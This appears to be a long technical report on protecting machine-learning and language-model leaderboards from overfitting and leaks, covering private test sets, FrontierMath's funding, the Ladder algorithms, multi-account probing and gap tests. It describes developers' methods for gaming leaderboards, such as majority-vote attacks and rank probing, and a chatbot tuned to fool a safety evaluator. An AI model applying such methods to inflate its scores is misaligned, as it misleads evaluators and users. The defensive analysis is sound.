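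Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services, restricted repeat testing when it launched its SEAL leaderboards, which rank language models on unpublished prompts. According to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), a model normally qualifies only the first time its developer has any model tested on a given set of prompts. After that, Scale AI assumes that the developer may have logged the prompts. It can make an exception for a major launch if it considers the risk of overfitting low, but it then lists the model in grey with a warning.

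The first-exposure rule doesn't require anyone to prove misuse. However, a developer's next model cannot get a normal score on the same prompts, so readers cannot compare it directly with its predecessor. NitiBench+ lists five Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and its successor 5.2, and adds new releases as they appear. Under a first-exposure rule, it would soon need new questions to keep doing this. Scale AI planned to refresh its prompts several times a year, which would let developers return but make scores from different periods harder to compare.

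### Private speech data on the Open ASR Leaderboard

In May 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, added hidden data to its public Open ASR Leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks speech-recognition models by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It had used public recordings and open scoring code since 2023. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes the change as a defence against developers who train on the public test recordings or look for training data that closely resembles them.

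Two data suppliers, Appen and DataoceanAI, provided 11 private sets totaling about 30 hours of English speech. The speakers have American, Australian, British, Canadian or Indian accents, and some read from a script while others talk freely. To enter the leaderboard, a developer reports results on the public recordings. The maintainers check those results, run the model on the private recordings, and ask the developer to confirm the outcome.

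Hugging Face shows developers an overall average and averages for scripted speech, conversational speech, American accents and other accents, but does not publish a score for each private set. With a score for each set, a developer could see which supplier's recordings or which accent to work on, then buy or collect similar data. The broader averages still show where a model is weak, which is useful to both developers and users.

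The private results also do not count towards the default ranking, which still depends entirely on public recordings and is as easy to inflate as before. They help only visitors who switch them on. A column then shows how many places each model gains or loses.

In a comment under the announcement, the researcher Wei Chu pointed out that both suppliers of the private data also sell training data to companies that build speech-recognition models, and urged the maintainers to be careful about mixing the private data into the evaluation. The maintainers completely agreed and said this was why the default average leaves the private sets out. Chu also said that many good open datasets go unnoticed because their creators have no sales teams, and asked for a way to recommend them. The maintainers replied that anyone could already propose a dataset through the project's GitHub page.

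Hugging Face had anticipated part of the objection in its announcement. It had asked both suppliers not to give the test recordings to their clients, but acknowledged that similar recordings from the same supplier could still help, so it used more than one supplier. Each supplier counts for half of the overall private average, so a developer who buys from only one and lowers its model's error rate on that supplier's recordings by two points improves the average by one point. Using two suppliers does not reduce the advantage of a developer who buys from both.

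This is distribution tuning on the private side, and it can hide overfitting to the public recordings. A developer who does both gets inflated scores on both sets, so the gap between them may look normal.

### Who checks the maintainer?

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) make the general case against private leaderboards run by data companies. Their main example is Scale AI, which evaluated models from OpenAI and Cohere while listing both companies as customers. Such an evaluator has a financial incentive to design tests that suit its clients. Bansal and Maini argue that bias can arise even without bad intent, because the same company may use similar tasks for training and testing, or employ the same people to write training examples and judge answers.

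Researchers simulated the effect of shared judges, using two language models in place of human staff. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set. Both copies then responded to 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each chose the better responses. The copy trained on GPT-4o's answers won 50.7 percent of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 39.1 percent when Claude judged.

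The experiment shows that a judge can favour models that learned from its own writing, but the effect may differ in size for human experts, who vary more than repeated runs of one model. It also provides little evidence about tests with a single correct answer. Bansal and Maini had not seen this kind of bias in SEAL's rankings. They ask evaluators to publicly disclose their financial interests and to separate the staff who produce training data from those who run evaluations.

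A developer that pays for a benchmark may also get access to it. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI created with money from OpenAI. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to their solutions, except for a set of 50 problems, still in preparation, for which it would receive only the questions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about these arrangements, and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most contributors had expected only Epoch AI to use their work. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and disclosed it around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model.

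In reply to a forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept that promise, so the 50 problems whose solutions Epoch withheld mattered as independent evidence. But withholding only the solutions is a fairly weak safeguard, because a company with the questions can try to solve them itself or look for training material on the same topics.

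Later figures allow a rough check. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it had the questions for all 290 problems in the benchmark's main section and the solutions to 237. In a harder section it had 28 of 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 entirely to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's results on both parts:

| Section | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Problems held out by Epoch AI |
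|---|---|---|
| Main section | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Harder section | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Training on the available solutions should raise the scores in the middle column. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on those problems than on the held-out ones in the main section, but much worse in the harder section. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The two sections have only 53 and 20 held-out problems, so the standard errors on the held-out scores are about 7 and 11 points. The comparison therefore gives no good evidence of misuse, but it could easily miss a moderate advantage.

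### Publishing the design but not the questions

Truong and colleagues propose that maintainers keep a benchmark's content private, including the questions and answer key, but publish its design, which covers the ability the test should measure and the evidence that its scores measure it. Outsiders could then dispute the test's purpose and method without seeing the questions.

Their closest working example is NIST's face recognition testing programme. NIST tests every company's algorithm on the same images and in the same computing environment, and often keeps the images secret even after an evaluation ends. It publishes its protocols and detailed reports, including error rates for different demographic groups, and any company may enter. Much of the trust in its results comes from its position as a neutral government body with no product to sell, which a private data company cannot acquire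 by publishing better documentation.

The proposal is less clear about scoring rules. Truong and colleagues count the rule for marking answers as content, which should stay private, but elsewhere ask maintainers to disclose their scoring methods. The choice matters for AILuminate, whose evaluator is a set of language models that mark answers. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their verdicts. If developers had the evaluator, they could use it to block every chatbot answer it would mark as harmful. The chatbot would then get a perfect score while still being unsafe in ways the evaluator misses. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the evaluator's mistakes.

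Developers can still learn something about the evaluator, because MLCommons offers an online practice test that uses the same private evaluator as the official one. A chatbot adapted to the evaluator's tendencies would score better on both practice and official prompts, so comparing the two scores would not reveal the adaptation. MLCommons addresses this partly through rules that prohibit techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety and require the advertised system to be the same as the tested one. It can permanently ban a system for violations, even accidental ones.

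A test's public design does not help outsiders find faulty questions either. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 more, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42 percent of problems. Most mathematicians could not have found these errors earlier, since only a handful of the problems are public. Public questions can be faulty too. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites an OpenAI audit, which found that about 30 percent of the tasks in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, were broken.

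Ganhotra proposes that an audit trail accompany every score. Maintainers would report what they found and removed during manual review, which unstated requirements the tests impose, how they checked for leaks, and how models score on any cleaner subset. Ganhotra wants companies to meet the same standard for internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for instance, it reported 73.1 percent on its own coding test without describing the test's contents. Maintainers could disclose all of this without publishing the questions, but readers would still have to trust them to report it honestly.

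Cryptography can remove some of that need for trust. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng et al., 2025) describes a prototype called PeerBench, in which test writers publish a hash of each item before any model answers it. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from the code alone. After testing, a public source of random numbers selects some items for the writer to reveal. Other participants recalculate the hashes to confirm that the items haven't changed, then rerun the models to check the reported scores.

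Suppose the maintainer of the hypothetical leaderboard secretly changed 20 of the 400 private items after seeing the results. If the maintainer must reveal 40 randomly chosen items, the probability that they include at least one changed item is about 88 percent. The revealed items become public and need replacing from the reserve. Matching hashes show only that the maintainer did not alter the items afterwards. The maintainer could still have written biased questions from the start or shown them to a favoured developer.

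PeerBench deals with leaks by using each item in only one round, which might last a month, and scoring only models that developers released before the test writers began that round's items. Afterwards the writers publish everything, so outsiders can look for bias and errors. Using items only once also solves the API logging problem, because a provider's logs contain only questions that no later model will face. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that good questions are hard to write and that some reuse may be necessary. With monthly rounds, the hypothetical leaderboard would need 4,800 new private items a year.

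## Limiting what each submission reveals

A maintainer can slow adaptive overfitting by telling developers less about each submission. The usual unit of information is the bit, the amount gained from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. Feedback totalling b bits can lead a developer to at most 2ᵇ different next submissions. Replacing k with 2ᵇ in the Hoeffding bound gives a worst-case error of order √(b/n), so releasing a quarter as many bits halves it.

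### Batches, daily limits and rounding

In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of 71 research-level physics problems. They published one solution as an example and kept the answers to the other 70 private. Developers upload a model's answers to a grading server, which accepts only complete sets of 70, returns the share of correct answers, and allows each account ten submissions in 24 hours. Each problem took more than 40 hours of expert work, so replacing the 70 after a leak would take at least 2,800 hours.

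A set can contain from 0 to 70 right answers, so the accuracy figure has 71 possible values and reveals at most log₂ 71, or 6.15 bits. A separate result for each problem would reveal up to 70 bits. A developer who can roughly predict the score learns less than the maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on the original problems, 35.7 percent or about 25 right answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*. A developer who expects 25 right answers, give or take four, learns about four bits from the exact number.

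Requiring full batches prevents a developer from testing one answer on its own, but the developer can still compare the scores of different batches. Replacing one answer with an obviously wrong one lowers the accuracy by one seventieth if the original was right. One ordinary batch and 69 altered ones would therefore reveal which of the 70 answers are right, which takes seven days at ten submissions a day. Changing several answers at once can be faster, but each submission reveals at most 6.15 bits, so no method can guarantee identifying all the right answers in fewer than 12 submissions.

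The value of that pattern depends on the kind of answer. On a yes-or-no test, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. CritPt's answers include long decimal numbers and algebraic expressions, so a developer who learned that one was wrong would still have to solve the problem. Confirmed right answers are more useful, because a developer could collect them from several models and train the next model on them.

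These limits do little against simple selection. Picking the best of ten versions takes only 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), and a developer can do it in a day. With 70 problems and an accuracy of 35.7 percent, the standard error is 5.7 points, so the best of ten equally good and independent versions would score 8.8 points too high on average. If each pair of versions gave different results on 15 percent of the problems, the best score would still be 5.0 points too high on average. The small number of problems matters more here than the number of bits revealed.

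Rounding scores offers limited protection. If CritPt's server rounded scores to the nearest ten percentage points, there would still be 11 possible values, so each submission could reveal up to 3.5 bits. When Blum and Hardt studied Kaggle, it rounded scores to five decimal places, which hides nothing on a test of 4,000 questions because different scores are at least 0.00025 apart. Even rounding to steps of 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points on 4,000 questions, does not stop an attacker from taking a majority vote of random answer lists, because a coarse score is enough to separate the luckier lists from the rest.

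### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder withholds most scores altogether. It uses error rates, where lower is better, and a margin that the maintainer fixes in advance. For each submission, the server does the following:

1. It computes the submission's error on the test set.
2. If this error is below the developer's last published error by more than the margin, the server publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
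3. Otherwise, the server repeats the last published error.

The first submission always gets a score. With a margin of 0.01, four submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual error | Must be below | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | No requirement | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.296 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.283 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.279 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The second submission is slightly better than the first, but the developer would have seen the same 0.30 if it had been much worse. The fourth is the best, but it doesn't change the leaderboard either.

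Because every new score is at least one margin lower than the last, a developer who starts at 0.30 can receive fewer than 30 further scores, however many models they submit. Blum and Hardt show that, for a margin η, a record of the whole history of k submissions needs at most

(1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits.

For 400 submissions and a margin of 0.01, the Ladder reveals at most about 1,800 bits, compared with up to 4,800 on an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 items. For 10,000 submissions, the Ladder's limit rises only to about 2,200 bits, while the ordinary leaderboard's rises to 120,000.

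A smaller margin makes the published score more precise but lets the server publish more often. Leaving out logarithms, the number of new scores is at most of order 1/η, so the possible overfitting is of order √(1/(ηn)), while rounding and withheld improvements add an error of order η. The two are equal when η is about 1/n^(1/3). With the logarithms restored, Blum and Hardt's bound on the error is of order

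(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

With high probability, the published score stays within this bound of the true error of the best model the developer has submitted so far. This holds however the submissions are chosen, including in deliberate attacks, but it does not guarantee an accurate score for every model. Earlier work had shown that, under a standard computational hardness assumption, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models. Blum and Hardt avoid this limit by tracking only the best model so far.

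The guarantee needs a very large test set. Zheng (2015) estimates in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* that keeping the error within 0.1 takes about 1,000 items, and within 0.01 about a million. These figures leave out constants and the logarithm of the number of submissions. With 400 submissions and an error of 0.01, Zheng's full formula gives more than ten million items. Few benchmarks are close to that size, so in practice the case for the Ladder depends on how it performs in tests.

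Zheng also gives a simpler version of the rule, in which the server displays each developer's best score so far, rounded to the chosen precision. This produces the same four published errors in the example. The rounding acts as a margin of half a step.

### A margin that adjusts itself

A margin that suits the start of a contest may be too large near the end, when improvements are smaller. This concern led Blum and Hardt to design a version that sets the margin automatically, and *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) repeats it. The server compares the new submission with the current best on each item, takes the standard deviation s of the differences, and uses s/√n as the margin, which is one standard error of the difference between the two scores. On 1,000 items, the margin is about 1.2 points for two models that differ on 15 percent of items and 0.6 points for two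 that differ on 4 percent.

One standard error is a lenient requirement. A submission exactly as good as the current best, and chosen without feedback, would pass about 16 percent of the time. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because real submissions depend on earlier scores and the server doesn't correct for running the test many times.

They simulated the coin-toss attack against this version with 4,000 scored labels, adapting it to use only the lists that set a new record. The attack inflated the score no more than picking the luckiest single list would, which for 400 lists is about 2.3 points instead of 7.1. Even without a margin, only six or seven of the 400 lists would set a record on average, and a vote among so few adds little.

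Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality through the Ladder, and the rankings hardly changed. In the private top ten, sixth and eighth place swapped, and in the public top ten only places five to seven changed. Most of the differences among the leaders were too small to be meaningful. When Blum and Hardt tested the public top ten on the private data, only two of the other nine entries differed significantly from the first-placed one after a correction for multiple tests. The replay shows that the Ladder would have done little harm in this contest, but the contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the replay cannot show how much the Ladder would help where overfitting is serious.

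Zheng points out that the automatic margin has its own weakness. A developer can submit a list of yes-or-no answers and then change two at a time. The standard deviation between two nearly identical lists is very small, so the margin shrinks to about 1.4 items. If both changes are right, the score improves by two items and the server publishes it. The developer keeps that pair, tries another, and can keep raising the score without solving the task. A fixed margin of 0.01 on 1,000 items, or 10 items, would have hidden each of these two-item gains.

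### Hardt's attack and the noisy Ladder

Hardt later found an attack on the fixed-margin Ladder too. The coin-toss method fails against the Ladder mainly because the server soon stops publishing new scores, so the attack uses easy questions to trigger more of them. Suppose a developer is certain of the answers to 300 of the 1,000 public items. The developer deliberately answers all 300 wrong at first, then corrects some in each new submission while guessing at random on the other 700. The corrections lower the error enough to trigger a new score. The developer subtracts the known effect of the corrections to learn how well the random guesses did, then combines the better guesses in a majority vote.

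With a margin of 0.01, each new score uses up about ten of the easy answers, so the developer can get only about 30 scores this way. That is far fewer than on an ordinary leaderboard, but Hardt proves that it is enough to matter in the worst case. No rule that publishes scores close to the actual test results can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than about 1/n^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so improving on the Ladder requires publishing slightly wrong scores.

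The Shaky Ladder, Hardt's successor to the Ladder, uses random noise to limit what each submission reveals. The server adds one random number to the submission's error and another to the threshold before comparing them. If the submission passes, the server publishes its error with fresh noise and draws new noise for the next threshold. The developer therefore can't work out exactly how a small change affected the score.

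The following table compares the theoretical results, omitting constant factors. The last row gives a limit that no rule can beat, even when developers choose all their models in advance.

| Rule | Order of the worst-case error | Items needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score | √(k/n) | 4 times as many |
| Ladder | (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) | 8 times as many |
| Shaky Ladder | (log²(k) × log(kn)/n²)^(1/5) | 5.7 times as many |
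| Limit for any rule | √(log k/n) | 4 times as many |

The last column leaves out the slow growth of the logarithms. The Ladder needs more extra items than an ordinary leaderboard to halve its error, but its error barely grows with the number of submissions.

In Hardt's simulations, noise of about three times a random submission's standard error removed most of the inflation from a majority vote. This was less than the theory required, but it is still a lot for a leaderboard. It comes to 2.4 points on 4,000 yes-or-no questions and 4.7 on 1,000, enough to reorder most of the entries on a crowded list. The simulations added noise to ordinary scores and did not run the complete Shaky Ladder. If an ordinary leaderboard added fresh noise to every score, a developer could cut the noise to a third by submitting the same answers nine times and averaging the results. The Shaky Ladder makes this harder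 by publishing a new score only when a submission passes the threshold.

### The reusable holdout

The Shaky Ladder borrows its noise from differential privacy, a set of methods for releasing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person in it. In a benchmark, the test items take the place of the people. If no single item can noticeably change what the server publishes, a developer can't learn much about individual items. This protection weakens gradually, by a calculable amount, as the server answers more questions, even when each question depends on the previous answers.

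In 2015, Dwork and colleagues applied this idea in the reusable holdout, a method for an analyst who explores a training set freely and checks the findings on a holdout set. The analyst might ask for a model's accuracy or the correlation between two variables. A program computes the value on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold that includes some noise. If the difference is below the threshold, the program returns the training value. Otherwise, it returns the holdout value with noise added.

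For example, with a threshold of about 0.04, a model might score 0.82 on the training data and 0.80 on the holdout. The program returns 0.82, and the analyst learns only that the holdout score is close. Another model might score 0.95 on the training data and 0.80 on the holdout because it has memorised the training examples. The program then returns about 0.81, showing the analyst that the scores differ and using up part of a fixed budget. Checking findings that hold up uses almost none of this budget, so the holdout can be reused many times. According to Google Research, the number of possible uses is roughly the square of the number of items in the holdout.

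This suits an analyst better than a leaderboard. The program needs a training score for comparison, but a competition organiser often receives only a list of predictions for the test items, and companies train language models on data they do not share. An analyst also needs trustworthy answers to many different questions, while a leaderboard only has to track each developer's best model. The Ladder is designed for this narrower task, and Google Research recommends it for leaderboards because it is more accurate there.

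### What developers lose

Withholding scores hides real progress as well as luck. Suppose a developer reduces a model's error by 0.4 percentage points every month, and the Ladder's margin is one point. The published score moves only every two or three months, so the developer can't tell which changes to the model helped. On SWE-bench Verified, a one-point margin would have hidden more than half of the 2025 rises in the top score until later gains added up, although many of those rises may have been luck.

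A developer with a separate validation set can measure small improvements there and use the leaderboard only for an occasional check. Blum and Hardt suggest that careful developers already behave a little like the Ladder. If they respond only when a new model scores well above their previous best, they extract little information from the test set, even when the leaderboard shows every score. This could help explain why some heavily used test sets show little overfitting.

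A single overall score also gives developers little information about what to fix. CritPt's problems come from 11 areas of physics, and its accuracy figure does not show whether a model failed on astrophysics or on quantum information. Hugging Face accepted a milder form of this drawback when it withheld the results for each private speech set. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* adds that users and developers have opposite interests. Users trust a result most when the developer has never seen the test data, but the developer then has little reason to trust it.

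Zheng objects that an organiser with a million labelled test items might do more good by releasing them as training data, so that competitors could build better models. The objection applies mainly to contests that want the Ladder's full guarantee. A maintainer with 1,000 items can still use its rule to reduce the feedback, but will not have a useful bound on the remaining error.

### Developers with several accounts

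Limits on individual developers work only if the maintainer can tell developers apart. With five accounts, one developer could make 50 submissions a day to a server like CritPt's. The Ladder has the same problem if it keeps a separate record for each account. Zheng shows that the Ladder's error bound grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts double it. A developer who opens a new account for every submission gets a score every time, as on an ordinary leaderboard.

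Exact ranks can reveal the test answers even if the scores are hidden. Zheng describes a developer with two accounts on a yes-or-no test. The first account submits random answers, and the second submits the same list with one answer changed. The higher-ranked list has the right answer to that question. The developer copies that list, changes the next answer, submits it from the other account, and compares the ranks again. After about as many submissions as there are questions, the developer has every answer right without seeing a score. Showing nearly equal entries as tied prevents this, because one changed answer no longer affects the rank.

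*Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues, 2025) reviews four years of computer-vision contests in which competitors trained models on small datasets. The organisers hid the test labels and limited how often each competitor could get a score. They saw some evidence that competitors were registering several accounts to get around the limit, but could not prove it and took no action.

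The organisers of ToothFairy2, a contest on identifying structures in dental scans, had stronger evidence. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* quotes their account from July 2026. Several accounts had identical scores on many structures and test cases, which independently trained models would almost never produce. The organisers asked the account holders to explain, got no reply, and removed the duplicates from the final ranking. This check catches only careless competitors, because a team that submitted a different model from each account would have different scores. Such a team would also learn more from those scores. For future contests, the organisers planned to verify teams and look for near-duplicates as well as exact copies.

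As a technical alternative, Blum and Hardt propose running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. A new entry has to beat the score in a given place by the margin, whoever submitted it, so opening another account does not reset the score to beat. The disadvantage is that a newcomer whose model scores close to an existing entry may not get its own score.

CritPt previously allowed each account ten submissions a day, and account holders could request a different limit (Artificial Analysis, *API Access*). For the revised benchmark, CritPt v2, Artificial Analysis' *API Documentation (Free API)* restricts grading to approved labs and researchers, who apply from an institutional email address and describe their intended use. The default limit is still ten a day. Requiring approval makes it much harder to open many accounts, but it also excludes independent developers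 without an institution. The new server returns slightly more than the accuracy, including counts of answers that timed out or could not be graded. These counts depend mostly on the submitted code and the server, so they probably reveal little about the hidden answers.

### Ten thousand scores on 100 tasks

Feedback from a private leaderboard builds up when the same tasks are reused for years. Four ARC competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks for their running leaderboards and reported roughly 10,000 scores on them. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) gives that figure only as an order of magnitude. The 2024 contest alone received 17,789 entries, though some may not have produced a score.

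A score on 100 tasks has 101 possible values, so it reveals at most 6.7 bits, and 10,000 scores could reveal up to 67,000 bits. The real amount was certainly much smaller, because competitors submitted programs that ran without internet access, many scores were similar, and no competitor saw all the feedback. But competitors could see which changes to a program raised its score and infer what kinds of puzzle were in the set. Since the organisers published winning programs, later competitors could also start from methods that had already done well on those 100 tasks.

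The organisers did not estimate how much this feedback had inflated the scores, but one comparison suggests that the effect on the 2024 winner, the ARChitects, was not very large. Their entry scored 53.5 percent on the heavily used private tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same entry scored 56.0 percent on the semi-private set, another 100 tasks that the organisers had introduced only in mid-2024. If the program had depended heavily on peculiarities of the private tasks, it should have done worse on the semi-private set. However, this comparison could easily miss a moderate amount of overfitting, because with 100 tasks in each set the standard error of each score is about five points, and the organisers suspected that their sets were not equally hard.

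The 2025 competition used a semi-private set for leaderboard scores and a private set to decide the prize, with 120 tasks in each. The old private set had served both purposes. The organisers tested the tasks on people and divided them so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between the sets. Competitors could then adjust their systems in response to as many leaderboard scores as they liked without learning anything directly about the private tasks.

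The separation helps much more than the larger test set, since going from 100 to 120 tasks reduces the standard error by only about 9 percent. However, Chollet and colleagues committed to running the ARC-AGI-2 contest again in 2026, and the protection would be weaker if they kept the same final tasks.

For the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* also excludes public-set scores from the official leaderboard because they had become meaningless. The organisers released a program that gets 100 percent on the public tasks by replaying recorded human solutions. They run every model with the same instructions and without custom software, so a developer can no longer raise the official result by adjusting the prompt or the surrounding program. A developer can still respond to a published score by training a new model.

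## Testing the gap between public and private scores

On the hypothetical leaderboard, a developer's model scores 82 percent on the 1,000 public items and 76 percent on the 400 private ones, a public-private gap of six points. The two sets contain different items, so their chance errors are independent and the variances add:

SE(gap) = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ),

where p₁ and n₁ are the accuracy and number of items on the public set, and p₂ and n₂ are those on the private set. For this model, the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/1,000 + 0.76 × 0.24/400) = 0.0246, or 2.46 points. Three quarters of the variance comes from the smaller private set.

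Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 6/2.46, or about 2.4. If the model's true accuracy were the same on both sets, chance would produce a gap of six points or more only about 0.7 percent of the time. A maintainer looking for inflated public scores would normally use a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, which flags any z above 1.645, including this one.

### Correcting for harder private items

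The test assumes that the two sets are equally hard. The maintainer can check this by running reference models, frozen models that nobody has tuned to the benchmark, on both sets. A model's excess gap is its public-private gap minus the typical gap of the reference models. If the reference models average two points lower on the private set, the developer's excess gap is four points and z falls to 4/2.46, or 1.6, so the model now narrowly passes.

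This calculation treats the two-point correction as exact. If the correction is the average gap of five reference models with independent errors, its standard error is about 1.1 points, which lowers z to 1.5. But all the models answer the same items, so subtracting the reference gap also removes much of the error they share.

To take advantage of this, the maintainer can compare results item by item. For each item, the maintainer takes the developer's result (1 or 0) and subtracts the share of reference models that got it right. The excess gap is the average of these differences on the public set minus their average on the private set. If the models are about equally accurate and any two of them differ on a share d of the items, then with m reference models

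SE(excess gap) = √( (d/2)(1 + 1/m)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ).

Mania and colleagues found a d of 15 percent for image classifiers. With that value and five reference models, the standard error is 1.77 points and z is 2.3. The same four-point excess gap is then fairly strong evidence, which is a good reason to keep every model's result on every item.

The correction can be much larger than two points. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared models' accuracy on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases of them. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording, because paraphrasing had made the endings harder to tell apart. Nearly every model would have looked contaminated if the clean models' gap had not been subtracted.

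The private set can also be easier. In a 2026 contest on reconstructing moving scenes, every entry scored higher on the private 75 percent of the data than on the public 25 percent. *Gallileo-4D* (2026), which describes one of the entries, reports that its system gained 0.028 and rose a place, and concludes that the system did not degrade on the larger set. However, the two entries just below it gained 0.034 and 0.039, and the winner gained 0.059. Because Gallileo-4D gained less than those three, it has a small positive excess gap relative to them, but without standard errors we cannot tell whether the difference is more than chance.

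A single average correction is too simple if the difference in difficulty depends on how strong a model is. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) therefore fits a curve to the scores of 20 reference models and a random guesser on the original benchmark and a comparison benchmark. The curve predicts a new model's original score from its comparison score. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 72 percent on the original and 60 percent on the comparison, a raw gap of 12 points. The curve predicts only 37 percent on the original, so the model scores 35 points higher than predicted.

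To measure the uncertainty, the program repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of both the items and the reference models. It resamples the models because even untuned models can differ in their true gaps, and testing more items does not remove that variation.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. It detected 89 percent of those trained on the original test items when the comparison benchmark was made of paraphrases. It detected 98 percent of all the contaminated models, including those trained on paraphrases, when the comparison used newly generated questions.

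Reference models may themselves have inflated scores. A contaminated reference model makes the test more lenient because it raises the gap that the maintainer regards as normal. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each of their 20 reference models against the others, using newly generated questions. They found five significant excess gaps of three to eight points and dropped Mistral-7B from the reference set.

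### Testing 40 developers at once

A one-sided 5 percent test wrongly flags one honest developer in 20. If the maintainer tests 40 honest developers and their errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent. Testing all 480 submissions in a year would produce about 24 false alarms.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With 40 developers, the threshold for each is 0.125 percent, or a z of 3.02. On the hypothetical leaderboard, an excess gap must be about 7.4 points to reach that threshold with the simple standard error, or 5.3 points with the item-by-item comparison. The correction keeps the probability of even one false alarm to at most 5 percent, even if the developers' errors are related.

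The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Dekoninck and colleagues used, is less strict. The maintainer sorts the p-values (the probability of a gap at least that large by chance) from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/40, the second with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. The maintainer then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that developer and everyone before it. For example, p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 are below their limits of 0.00125, 0.0025 and 0.00375, so the procedure would flag all three developers, whereas the Bonferroni correction would flag only the first. The procedure allows some false accusations, but limits them to 5 percent of those flagged on average.

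Another option is to confirm a suspicious result on reserve items. Xiao and Cheng did something similar when they tested 47 public models on four benchmarks, checking each of the 188 combinations against both paraphrased and newly generated questions. Only three combinations showed unusual contamination on both. A second private set gives the model a new private score but leaves its public score unchanged, so a developer who was simply lucky on the public items would still show a gap.

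The public leader is the model most likely to have had that kind of luck, because selection alone makes the highest public score too high on average. If 40 equally good models differ pairwise on 15 percent of the 1,000 public items, the highest score is inflated by 1.9 points on average, so the leader should show a gap of about two points even if every developer submitted only once. A maintainer who tests only the leader should therefore check whether the excess gap is clearly above two points, rather than above zero.

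Selection was probably stronger on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which listed thousands of models. Dekoninck and colleagues tested its top three models with seven billion parameters and found an excess gap of about seven points on GSM8K for each. They suggest selection as a possible cause, since developers were merging existing models and choosing the settings by benchmark score. Luck in a single round of selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because even among 5,000 equally good and independent models, the best score on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions would exceed the model's true accuracy by at most about five points on average. Repeated tuning or exposure to the questions probably contributed too.

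### How large a gap the test can detect

A test's power is the probability that it detects a gap that really exists. To have 80 percent power in a one-sided 5 percent test, the true excess gap has to be

(1.645 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.5 × SE.

The first number is the threshold, and the second is the margin needed for four in five results to exceed it despite chance error. With the Bonferroni threshold for 40 developers, the multiplier rises to about 3.9.

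The following table gives the smallest excess gap the test detects with 80 percent probability, for a model with about 80 percent accuracy. The figures are calculated as if the reference gap were known exactly, and without the item-by-item comparison.

| Public items | Private items | One developer | 40 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 5.9 points | 9.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 4.0 points | 6.2 points |
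| 1,000 | Unlimited | 3.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.0 points | 3.1 points |

On the hypothetical leaderboard, even a developer whose public score is four points too high would more likely than not pass. Adding private items alone could not make a two-point gap reliably detectable, because the chance error on the 1,000 public items is too large. To detect that gap reliably, the maintainer would need about 5,000 items in each set, or about 2,800 in each with the item-by-item comparison and five reference models.

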